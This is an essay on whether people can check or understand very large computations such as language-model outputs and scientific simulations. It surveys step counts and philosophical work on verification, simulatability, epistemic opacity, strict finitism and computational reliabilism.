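# Whether people can check very large computations step by step

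## How large the computations are and what it means to check one

Some computations have more steps than a person could go through in a lifetime, such as those that produce a single answer from a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) or a 200-terabyte computer proof. People still rely on the results. Philosophers of science, mathematicians, complexity theorists and AI researchers have asked whether a person can check a computation this large, and whether checking it would be enough to understand it.

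A *step* is one elementary operation, small enough for a person to confirm alone, such as one multiplication or one use of a rule of inference. *Verification* means establishing that an output follows from the given program and input. *Understanding* means being able to explain why a computation gives its results and to predict what it would do on other inputs. A computation is *human-checkable* if people can confirm a claim about it in the time they have. It matters a good deal whether that claim concerns verification or understanding.

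### How many steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, it does multiplications and additions using its parameters, the numbers set during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that this takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Researchers still use this estimate, for example in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). A model that has one trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token therefore does about 2 × 10^12 operations per token.

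A person redoing these operations by hand at ten seconds each, which is quick for multiplying two decimals, would finish 2,880 in an eight-hour day. Working 250 days a year, they would finish 720,000 a year and 36 million (3.6 × 10^7) in a 50-year career. Redoing the operations for one token would take about 55,000 such careers, and for a 500-token answer about 28 million.

Many models don't use every parameter for each token. Designers often split a model into blocks and send each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters count. The compute table in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already counts parameters this way. With one parameter in eight active, the figure falls to about 7,000 lifetimes per token, and with one in thirty active, it falls to about 1,850. For one person to check a token within a career, the model could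 use at most 18 million of its trillion parameters on that token, or about one in 55,000.

The 2N estimate can also be too low, because it leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates the current token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the missing term as 2 × (number of layers) × (length of text) × (width), where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. The term is small for short texts, but in a model of the usual proportions with a width of 16,000, it equals 2N when the text reaches about 192,000 tokens.

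Training takes much more computation again, because the computer has to run each piece of text forwards through the model and then work backwards to adjust the parameters, which roughly triples the number of operations per token. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, still listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 3.6 × 10^7 operations per working lifetime, checking them all would take about 1.4 × 10^19 working lifetimes, or about 1.7 billion for each of the eight billion people alive.

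That is an outsider's estimate, and Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as good to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even if the true number were thirty times smaller, checking every step would still take more than 10^17 lifetimes. Epoch AI also puts the chip time at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, which it says is based on known details about the earlier Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. Together, the two estimates imply that one chip does about 16 million lifetimes' worth of steps per second.

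### What "checking" can mean

These figures all measure the time it takes to redo every operation. But "checking a computation" can mean at least four different things, and the long multiplication of 347 × 286 illustrates all of them.

A person checking 347 × 286 by long multiplication can confirm a single step, such as writing 2 and carrying 4 because 6 × 7 is 42. They can also verify the output by checking the three rows (2,082, 27,760 and 69,400) and adding them to get 99,242. A schoolchild can do this without knowing why the method works. Knowing what the method does in general is a further kind of understanding. It multiplies any two whole numbers, because splitting a number such as 286 into 200, 80 and 6 and adding the three products doesn't change the total. A person can also know why the result is 99,242. It ends in 2 because 6 × 7 does, and it is a little less than 100,000 because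 350 × 286 is 100,100 and 347 is three less than 350. Changing 347 to 348 would increase the result by exactly 286.

Verifying a computation shows that its output follows from its program, but the output can still be false. Scientists who build computer simulations distinguish verification from validation. For them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), verification means checking whether a simulation comes close to the true solutions of the model's equations, and validation means checking whether the model represents the world well enough for the purpose. Somebody who spent the 28 million lifetimes checking a language model's answer would confirm that the model gives that answer to that question, but not that the answer is right.

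In *Opacity thought through*, Claus Beisbart (2021) uses a thought experiment to argue that a person can verify a simulation without understanding it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the simulation's computations and has checked them all. She knows that a variable was above 1 at a certain step and above 0.8 one step earlier, but she may not grasp that the earlier value is the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to work out what would have happened if one of the operations had gone wrong.

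Beisbart perhaps underestimates what Susan knows. To check a step, she must know which earlier values went into it, so she knows how neighbouring steps are connected. But she may well not know how distant steps are connected, such as which starting assumptions made the final number large, and the thought experiment seems right about that. The multiplication has so few steps that knowing the connections between neighbouring steps is nearly enough to know the longer ones, but this is not true of a computation of 10^12 steps.

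### Numbers that anyone can print and nobody can read

Neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, pull these achievements apart even at a very small size. Here is a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and two inner units:

- The first unit multiplies each input by 0.8 and adds the results.
- The second unit multiplies each input by 1.3, adds the results, subtracts 1.3, and puts 0 in place of anything negative.
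- The output is 1.25 times the first unit's value minus 1.54 times the second's.

When both inputs are 1, the first unit comes to 1.6, the second to 1.3, and the output to 2.0 minus 2.002, which is about zero. Anyone can verify that in a minute. Seeing what the network does in general takes a little longer. The output is about 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1 and about 0 otherwise, because the second unit stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, when it cancels the first. Trying all four combinations of inputs is enough to confirm this, but with a hundred such inputs there would be about 10^30 combinations to try.

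The seven numbers in the recipe (0.8 twice, 1.3 twice, −1.3, 1.25 and −1.54) are the network's parameters, which stay the same for every input. The values 1.6 and 1.3 are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. A large model has far more of both. Its developer can print every parameter, and at 5,000 to a page, a trillion would fill 200 million pages. The printout would explain very little, because training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce errors, and nobody chooses each one for a reason, as a programmer would, or assigns it a meaning. A single parameter hardly has a meaning by itself. For example, doubling the second unit's three numbers and halving the −1.54 would leave the network's output exactly the same for every input.

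In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel makes the same point about networks that classify images. Given the image and the weights (the parameters that multiply inputs), a person could predict a smaller network's classification by tracing the responses of thousands of units. The person still wouldn't know why the network got the image right, or how much each unit had contributed.

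A forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, turns this into a test. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, then has to run it with pen and blank paper, without the study material. Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that tries out many possible continuations, passes even if working through one move by hand would take a very long time. A neural network fails because nobody could memorise its weights or learn how it decides by studying them for a few hours. One commenter objected that a large decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) also fails, simply because it is too long to remember, and the post's author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. The test therefore favours algorithms of any kind that a person can condense into something short.

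### Simulatability, opacity and transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the ambiguity can only span several orders of magnitude. Even with that allowance, a large language model is not simulatable. A week of hand calculation at the pace assumed above covers 14,400 operations, and a single token takes about a hundred million times as many.

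Lipton applies the test just as strictly to models usually considered easier to understand. A decision tree with a million end points may need only twenty questions for any one case, so a person could easily follow each prediction but could not go through the whole tree. He therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He also denies that decision trees or linear models (weighted sums of their inputs) are inherently transparent, since a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

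Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. This is different from splitting a computation up so that several people can share the checking. Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The seven-parameter network above is clearly simulatable, but it is harder to say whether it is decomposable, because its second unit has a simple description ("both inputs are 1") while the number 1.54 has none.

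Creel objects that simulatability is too easy to satisfy. A person might follow one path through a program, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, and know nothing about the rest. She thinks requiring the person to follow every path does not fix the definition, because there are infinitely many possible inputs and the person would need to understand how the parts work together to know that no path was missing.

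For philosophers of science the starting point is usually Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 that simulations are opaque because most of their steps are not open to direct inspection and verification. His definition of 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is more general. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. On this definition opacity is common and often curable. The way printers bind books is opaque to most readers, and an afternoon in a bindery would change that. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person who, being what they are, cannot know all the relevant elements, and he held that computer simulations are opaque to human beings in this way. (Computational reliabilism, the position that a reliable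 method can justify belief in its results even if nobody can see inside it, is one response.)

Beisbart sees a dilemma in the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a certain date, they are few enough for a scientist to know, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that they are all relevant. The same choice arises for a language model, where an element could be a whole token, the output of one layer or a single multiplication. Whether the model counts as opaque depends on which of these is chosen.

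Creel's own proposal is to stop treating transparency as one thing. She distinguishes three forms:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, that is, of the high-level rules that turn input into output. Climate models often lack it, because their builders add local patches that make the program run and have no basis in theory, until nobody can say quite which algorithm the whole carries out.
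- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no amount of reading the algorithm or the code would reveal it.

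She argues that any of the three can be present without the others. This disagrees with Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process down into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm. Her counterexample is trained networks. Researchers know how the learning procedure works, and they can trace every value in a small network, but they do not know how what the network has learned produces the result. They lack functional transparency, which more tracing does not provide.

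### Five views

The literature contains five views about very large computations, and they answer different questions. One view is that people lack only the time to check them. It concerns whether an idealised checker, a person of ordinary abilities with unlimited time, patience and paper, could in principle go through the whole computation, and what that person would then know. Those who hold that size alone makes a computation opaque ask how much this possibility matters to people who have only one career each. Others want to divide the work, and they have to show that many people, each looking at a small piece, can together establish what none of them could alone.

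The view that a few checks are enough depends on how much of a computation someone must read before they would probably find an error anywhere in it. Such checks are meant to verify the computation and may not help anyone understand it. People who think a short explanation can replace the whole computation care mainly about understanding, and their question is whether any true account of what the computation does is short enough for a person to read.

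## The view that only time is lacking

On this view, time is the only thing that stops a person from checking a model's whole answer. A 500-token answer from a trillion-parameter model consists of about 10^15 multiplications and additions. A person who can multiply and add decimals can check one of these operations, write down the result and go on to the next, and the billionth is no harder than the first. Checking all of them would take 28 million careers.

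The case for this view is stronger than it may look, because a computation that stops has finitely many steps and checking them requires no new sense. Some other things would stay beyond people however long they lived, such as hearing a dog whistle or counting all the whole numbers.

### The clerk with unlimited paper

Alan Turing (1936) described an early version of the idealised checker when he set out to define which numbers a fixed procedure can compute. At the time, a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living. Turing compared such a person to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, since human memory is limited. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine and serves as its paper. The machine reads one square at a time, and its condition and the symbol in that square determine what it does next. To defend the comparison, Turing described a clerk who works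 on squared paper and takes in only a few symbols at once. The clerk can stop at any point and resume later, provided he leaves a note of how to continue.

These limits all apply to a single moment. Turing set no limit on how long the clerk works or how much paper he uses, because he wanted to know what a procedure could compute at all. His difficult claim was that a machine can do whatever the clerk does. The view that only time is lacking depends on the converse, that the clerk can do whatever the machine does. This is much easier to accept, because the clerk only has to follow the machine's table of rules. With the note, he also doesn't have to remember the first billion steps to do the next one.

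*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) includes a similar idealisation in its definition of surveyability. Durán and Formanek treat a computation as a justification of its result, so the "relevant elements" in Humphreys's account of opacity become the steps of an argument. A person can fail to know these steps either because the computer produces and discards them too fast for her to see, or because she can see them all but cannot check them against the rules. They call a justification *surveyable* if and only if it is finite in length and can be checked in finite time. Taken literally, this means that any computation that eventually stops is surveyable, including the training of Grok 4.

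Durán and Formanek restrict "possible" to what human beings can do with limited time, space and mental capacity. They point out that if it meant only "free of contradiction", nothing obvious in human nature would prevent a person from surveying a computation of any finite length, and Humphreys's notion of essential opacity would lose its point. With the restriction in place, they agree with Humphreys that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, but they argue for trusting the results anyway on the basis of computational reliabilism. The word "finite" can't supply the restriction, because 28 million careers are finite too. The length of a human life rules them out, but the definition doesn't state this limit.

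The definition also depends on what the person already knows. In one of their examples, somebody who understands a half-adder, the small circuit that adds two binary digits, may accept its result without checking how it works. Accepting larger steps leaves fewer to check, but each step would have to cover about 28 million operations for a person to check the 500-token answer within one career.

### Whose time is meant

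Strict finitists object to the idealisation itself. In *Wang's Paradox* (1975), Michael Dummett explains their position by contrasting it with traditional constructivism, the view that mathematical statements get their meaning from constructions and proofs that people are capable of carrying out. Traditional constructivists require only a capacity "in principle", even if a proof is too long for the whole human race to complete together. Strict finitists argue that people learn mathematics by working through examples they can finish, so their training can't have taught them what it would be to finish one that nobody can. Constructivists use an argument of the same form against platonists, who think mathematical statements are true or false whether or not anyone could find out.

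Magidor (2007) writes in *Strict Finitism Refuted?* that, for a strict finitist, a proof of 10^100 steps is not a proof. A strict finitist can likewise object that the claim that a person can check a very large computation "in principle" is really about a being who lives for more than a billion years and never tires. An actual person has no reason to believe an output just because such a being could confirm it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues more generally, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that the efficiency of a computation is more than a practical detail, even for someone who already knows that the computation is possible.

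Dummett rejected strict finitism because of a paradox. It relies on the idea that one more step never makes the difference, which also makes unlimited checking plausible. The paradox is that 0 is small, and if n is small then n + 1 is small, so every number is small. If "n is small" means "a person can take in a proof of n steps", both premises look true, but the conclusion is plainly false for 10^100. Unlike strict finitists, those who think only time is lacking can accept the conclusion, because they mean "can" in principle.

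Strict finitists can first reply that deriving the contradiction for 10^100 would take about 10^100 inferences, which by their standards is not a proof. Dummett avoided this objection by letting "n is small" mean "a person can take in a proof of n + 100 steps". Suppose a person can take in a proof of M − 100 steps but not one of M steps. A chain of M − 100 inferences then proves that M − 100 is small, which means that a person can take in a proof of M steps, contradicting the supposition. Dummett concluded that the rules governing such vague words are inconsistent and that strict finitism is untenable.

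Magidor thinks the strict finitist should deny the premise. If someone keeps adding grains of sand to a balance, one of them will tip it, even though no single grain ever seems enough. Reading speed and lifespan likewise set a sharp limit on the proofs a person can survey, even if nobody can find it. She also finds a gap in Dummett's argument. He lets the reader replace 100 with a larger margin, but the argument works only if a person can take in that many steps. A manageable number must cross the limit within 100 doublings, which suggests that a suitable margin exists. But this doesn't identify one, and a constructivist wants an example before accepting that something exists.

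Her point about the balance seems right, and it makes the lack of an exact boundary less of a problem. A person who made one check every second, day and night, for 80 years would make about 2.5 billion checks. A single token from a trillion-parameter model takes about 800 times as many. One person's true limit must be well below 2.5 billion, so the token is past it even if we don't know exactly where the limit lies.

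A better reply for defenders of "in principle" is that strict finitists idealise too. Anyone who says a mathematician can check a fifty-page proof assumes that she is well and that nobody interrupts her. Crispin Wright, who answered Dummett at length in an essay on strict finitism, allowed the verifier to be one person or a team. Yamada (2024), in *Wright's First-Order Logic of Strict Finitism*, reconstructs Wright's system and links it to traditional constructivism by the principle that a statement is verifiable in principle exactly when it is verifiable in practice with some finite extension of resources. If that is right, the two sides disagree about the amount of resources to allow, and there is no particular point at which verification becomes a different kind of thing.

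Still, as Yamada reports, Wright noticed that when resources are limited, verifying one statement may take so much work that a person can't go on to verify another, even though she could have verified either by itself. In the same way, a person might be able to check either half of a computation but not both. Being able to check each part in practice therefore doesn't imply being able to check the whole, yet the argument that only time is lacking relies on this inference across 10^15 steps.

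Complexity theory may not supply a principled line between computations people can check in practice and those they can check only in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the traditional contrast between problems that an efficient method solves in practice and problems that are decidable only in principle. Arteche (2021) contends in *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity* that the theory does not give strict finitists the framework they want. Language models illustrate one difficulty. Complexity theorists mostly classify problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer, and the work of producing a token grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The computation therefore counts as easy, even though nobody could check it in a lifetime.

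A limit of one career would at least mark what an individual can confirm for herself. A limit of the careers of everyone now alive would include the 500-token answer, which needs about 28 million people, or one in 290, but would still exclude Grok 4's training. Each of those 28 million people, however, would check only part of the answer. (In a related proposal called HCH, AI researchers replace one person thinking for a very long time with an imagined tree of people who each work briefly and pass sub-questions on.) No single limit seems right for every purpose, so anyone who claims that "a person can check" a computation should say how many people they mean, and for how long.

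### What happens to the slips

The idealised checker has unlimited time but ordinary abilities, so she would still sometimes make mistakes. If she got one check in a thousand wrong, she would make about a billion errors in 10^12 checks.

She can reduce these by checking every step several times and going with the majority. With 11 checks, the majority is wrong only if at least six of them are. If the checks go wrong independently, each with a chance of 0.001, the chance of a wrong majority on one step is

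P = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(11−k) ≈ 4.6 × 10^−16

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 11 checks go wrong. Nearly all of the sum comes from its first term, which is about 4.6 × 10^−16, because C(11, 6) is 462 and 0.001^6 is 10^−18. Over 10^12 steps, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is about 0.046 per cent.

| Checks per step | Chance of a wrong majority on one step | Expected wrong verdicts in 10^12 steps |
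|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−3 | 1 billion |
| 3 | 3 × 10^−6 | 3 million |
| 5 | 10^−8 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^−11 | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−13 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10^−16 | 0.0005 |

Each extra pair of checks makes it a few hundred times less likely that most of a step's checks are wrong, so a much longer computation needs only a few more checks per step. For the 10^15 steps of the 500-token answer, 11 checks per step would leave a 37 per cent chance of at least one wrong verdict, and 15 would reduce that chance to less than a thousandth of one per cent.

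Verification also doesn't require a vote on every step. Computers rarely get their arithmetic wrong, so almost all of the billion slips would be false alarms, and the checker could recheck the steps she had flagged. She could accept a step as soon as one check passes it, and reject it only after five checks in a row fail it. Over 10^12 steps, the chance that she would reject even one sound step is about 0.1 per cent. She would accept a faulty step about 0.5 per cent of the time. Rechecking adds about a thousandth to her work, whereas the vote of 11 multiplies it by 11.

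Both procedures require the checks to be independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the next no more likely. This is unlikely to hold when one person checks the same step repeatedly. If she takes a badly printed 7 for a 1, she will probably do it again, and if she has learned a rule wrongly, she will misapply it every time. If only one slip in a thousand has a cause like these, which affects every check of the step, then one step in a million will get the same wrong verdict however often she checks it. In 10^12 steps, that makes a million wrong verdicts.

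The checker could vary the method, for instance by checking a multiplication with a division, or ask other people to do some of the checks. These precautions help with misprints and one person's habits, but they help less with a mistake in a textbook that everyone has used. For the chance of a wrong verdict to stay below 0.1 per cent over 10^12 steps, shared causes would have to affect fewer than one step in 10^15, and testing whether the rate was that low would take about 28 million careers of checking. So the view depends not only on unlimited time but also on the checker's mistakes being almost perfectly independent, which more time does not ensure.

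### Doing every step without grasping the whole

Suppose slips are under control and the checker has confirmed every step. Two well-known thought experiments in the philosophy of mind describe someone in much the same position.

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines enlarging a machine built to think and perceive until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception cannot be explained mechanically and must belong to a simple substance, one without parts.

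John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, replaces the visitor with a worker. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which readers outside take for a native speaker's answers. Searle used this to argue against the claim that a computer understands language simply because it runs the right program. He argued that the man runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

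Leibniz and Searle asked whether a machine could have a mind, whereas the question here is what the person inside comes to know. Leibniz's example is weaker for that question than it first seems, because a visitor to a real mill can follow the motion from the water wheel to the stones and work out that the mill grinds corn. Parts pushing one another explain milling, even if Leibniz was right that they cannot explain perception.

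Searle's example applies better here. The man can verify any output by confirming that it follows from the rulebook and the question, but he can't say what the conversation was about. Someone checking a language model by hand is a little better off, since she can read the question and the answer. But the steps between them are only numbers, and she may understand those as little as the man understands the characters.

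According to the best-known reply to Searle, the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the paper, and the system as a whole does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but the answer doesn't affect checking, because both sides accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. If anything, the systems reply strengthens the doubt about checking, because it implies that a person can carry out every step of a process that understands something without sharing that understanding.

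A different reply helps the unhurried checker more. The man in the room only follows rules, but she has no reason to stop there. She can change an input and see which later values change, keep lists of patterns, guess what a group of numbers does and test the guess. A reader of the seven-parameter network does this on a tiny scale to get from its arithmetic to the description "exactly one input is 1". Susan, the super-scientist in Beisbart's thought experiment, could do it too if she went on to ask what would have happened had an operation gone differently. This takes more work than confirming the steps, but an unhurried checker has time for it.

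Unlimited time gives her one part of understanding, because she can predict what the computation would do on any other input by working through it by hand. But to explain why it gives its results, she needs an account that she can keep in mind, and her memory is no better than anyone else's. If the shortest true account fills a million pages, she can write it out and consult it a page at a time, but she is then in the same position as the man with the rulebook.

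## The view that size alone makes a computation opaque

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, bases his argument on what working scientists can do in practice, rather than on what the idealised checker could do with all the time she needs. In most simulations the steps are too numerous and too fast for any person or group to reproduce. Better training wouldn't help, which is why he calls the opacity essential.

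He thinks this situation began in the 1940s, when physicists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculations that use random numbers) on electronic computers. He compares it to large research teams, in which no member understands the whole. But he thinks the opacity of simulations has a different source, because someone on the team has worked through each part of the research, while a simulation has parts that no one can work through.

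Humphreys then argues more broadly that computers have become "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" in many sciences. Most philosophers since Locke have studied knowledge as something people gain with their own senses and reasoning, and he argues that this approach therefore no longer fits those sciences. People face what he calls the *anthropocentric predicament*, in which they have to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities.

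A simulation may have too many steps for people to check one by one, but that doesn't show that the simulation is right. A computer deserves trust in arithmetic because it rarely makes mistakes, and a badly written program is at least as hard to follow as a good one.

A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies Humphreys's idea to AI and calls a computation opaque if the person who must decide can't survey its steps in time. This limit is much shorter than a career. A computation that takes a week to check is opaque to a doctor who has to act within the hour. The post also notes that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations that were inscrutable in practice.

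### Opacity that size does not explain

San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists can reduce it. His example is a swinging pendulum, which obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical, L is the length and g is the strength of gravity. San Pedro says that standard methods can't solve this equation, so scientists use a simulation. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation that a student can solve on paper:

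θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Here θ₀ is the angle at which the swing starts. The scientist has replaced an opaque process with a transparent one, so San Pedro concludes that simulations need not be opaque. He considers the objection that the transparent process is no longer a computer simulation, and replies that choosing and simplifying a model is part of simulating. He leaves open whether the expert's knowledge merely absorbs the opacity.

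The example supports less than he claims, because the simpler equation describes an easier problem. For a one-metre pendulum, it gives 2.01 seconds per full swing at any angle, but a pendulum released from the horizontal takes 2.37. The original simulation is also too small to test Humphreys's argument. Simulating ten seconds of motion in steps of a hundredth of a second takes perhaps 20,000 operations, which a person could check in a week. Mathematicians can also solve the original equation exactly, using elliptic functions. Humphreys had already granted that a new class of functions could remove a simulation's opacity in this way.

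Beisbart accepts that simulations have too many steps to check, but thinks this is only one of the things that make them opaque. He defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Someone could explain that figure through the physics of the hardware, the computations, or the modelled climate. The last explanation is fairly easy to know. It consists of the starting conditions, the model's equations and evidence that the program solves them well enough.

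To understand the figure, a scientist should also be able to say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which changes would have produced 0.32 metres instead. The number of computations rules out one way of finding such answers, but the hardware and the modelled climate are also very difficult to reason about.

The Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, is the case that best separates Beisbart's view from Humphreys's. At each turn a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Beisbart points out that people struggle to understand how the outcomes arise even though these rules are simple. One starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 turns to settle down. A patient person could check every cell at every turn in a year or two and still be unable to say why it took 1,103 turns rather than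 200.

Scientists can change an input and run the simulation again, but Beisbart replies that this takes too much computing time and usually teaches them only rough tendencies. On one processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours per simulated month, or 220 days for the period from 1990 to 2100. Time matters much less for a language model, which can answer a changed question in seconds. His point about tendencies still applies, because a hundred new answers may show a tendency without explaining it.

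In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif describes another source of opacity, found even in small computations. Computers are universal, so the same elementary operations can serve a weather forecast or a payroll. A single addition therefore gives no clue to what the whole computation is about, unlike a single brush stroke in a picture, which may itself represent something.

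Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, departs furthest from Humphreys. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limits, so overcoming those limits would not remove it. For example, if a cosmic ray flips one bit during a run and the computer overwrites its intermediate values as it goes, nobody can find out afterwards which value changed, however long they live or fast they read. Running the program again would show only that something had gone wrong.

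A supporter of Humphreys could answer that this is still opacity to a person at a particular time, since someone who had recorded every value would know. But then a computer that keeps records would remove the opacity. As Alvarado argues, giving people greater abilities after the run would not help.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

People could believe hardly any simulation results if they had to follow every step first. Durán and Formanek reject this requirement, drawing on Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from it makes another good cup likely tomorrow, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a poor machine. In Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, the process is a simulation, and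 a scientist is justified in believing its result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

At a second stage, Durán and Formanek require the believer to show that the process is reliable, which Goldman did not require. A scientist who relies on a test must therefore have reasons for trusting it. For example, a simulation of neighbourhood segregation may start by placing households at random. If its random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

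They accept four kinds of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Researchers test the program against the model's equations and its results against measurements.
- *Robustness.* Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Techniques carry a record from earlier simulations.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results they would expect.

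They regard expert knowledge alone as weak evidence in most cases, and verification and validation as stronger evidence. But data are scarce in climate science, so researchers there have to rely more on expert knowledge.

Their main example compares two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, which Marco Ajelli and colleagues ran from the same starting conditions. One simulation represents individual Italians and their networks of contacts. The other, called GLEaM, divides the map into areas around airports and assumes that people within an area mix evenly. Verification would establish that each program computes the spread its model prescribes. The history of the techniques also matters, since the first simulation's commuting formula comes from transport research. Comparing the two simulations tests robustness. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but it infected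 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in GLEaM. Experts expected a gap of this kind, because the assumption of even mixing leaves out the structure of people's contacts. A health ministry could therefore rely more on the predicted date of the peak than on the predicted number of infections.

Durán and Formanek go further and say that the agreement gives good reason to believe that the simulations match the actual timing. That seems too strong, because both simulations used the same starting conditions. A mistake in those conditions would affect both, just as a misprint would affect a checker's result every time she reread it. Researchers would also have to compare the predictions with a real epidemic to learn about its actual timing.

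### What outside tests can miss

According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvarado later proposed treating simulations as scientific instruments, which engineers refine and calibrate until they work. Creel objects to treating a complex system as a mere instrument, because its users may then miss artefacts, which are results that come from the tool rather than the thing being studied. She also argues that people can often get partial transparency even when they cannot get full transparency.

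Her example of the Dark Energy Survey supports both sides. Durán and Formanek would count the comparison of the two software packages as a robustness test, but somebody had to look at the code to find the coding errors.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He groups the evidence of reliability into the technical performance of algorithms, scientific practice with computers, and the social processes through which researchers establish it. He also gives an example where he thinks transparency would mislead people. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They also took account of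 lighting, camera angle and clothing.

According to Durán, someone who relies on transparency could trace the classifier's verdict to particular facial measurements and feel justified in believing it. Under computational reliabilism, the classifier would count as unreliable, because high accuracy alone does not give an output scientific value.

The example also supports Creel. Suppose the people in one set of photographs smiled more often than those in the other. The network could then get a high score by detecting smiles, and random labels would destroy that pattern just as they would a real one, so neither of Wu and Zhang's results could reveal the artefact. Looking inside the network might reveal it, since the curve of the mouth is one of the features the network used. A reliabilist needs evidence about how researchers collected the photographs and what "criminal" means as a category,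 and partial transparency would help her know where to look.

Durán describes a case of such transparency. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Its developers can display a graph that links the drug to a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. A pharmacologist can check that link against laboratory evidence without following the search that found it. Durán would rightly add that the graph doesn't show the system is generally reliable, but the pharmacologist may only need to know about this drug.

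### Whether better construction would remove the opacity

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, attributes the opacity of large software to poor construction and denies that such software is essentially opaque. Programmers in a hurry write *kludges*, patched-together code that nobody fully understands, which later lead to errors and extra maintenance. He cites a study of a large, long-lived software system in which faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults within one. They were also six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release.

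Newman argues that nobody needs to inspect every path through well-built software, because its components interact only in limited, clearly defined ways. A program with 50 yes-or-no branches can have about 10^15 paths. If its designers divide it into ten components with five branches each, every component has 32 paths, so a person can check 320 paths and the connections between the components instead.

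Durán and Formanek reply that good construction itself creates opacity, because it deliberately hides detail. A programmer who uses a component sees its inputs and outputs, but not how it works inside or what the hardware does. Newman could accept this, since the programmer can look inside the component when something fails. A harder problem for Newman is that some systems are hard to divide cleanly. In a climate model, the ocean and atmosphere parts interact continually because the real ocean and atmosphere do.

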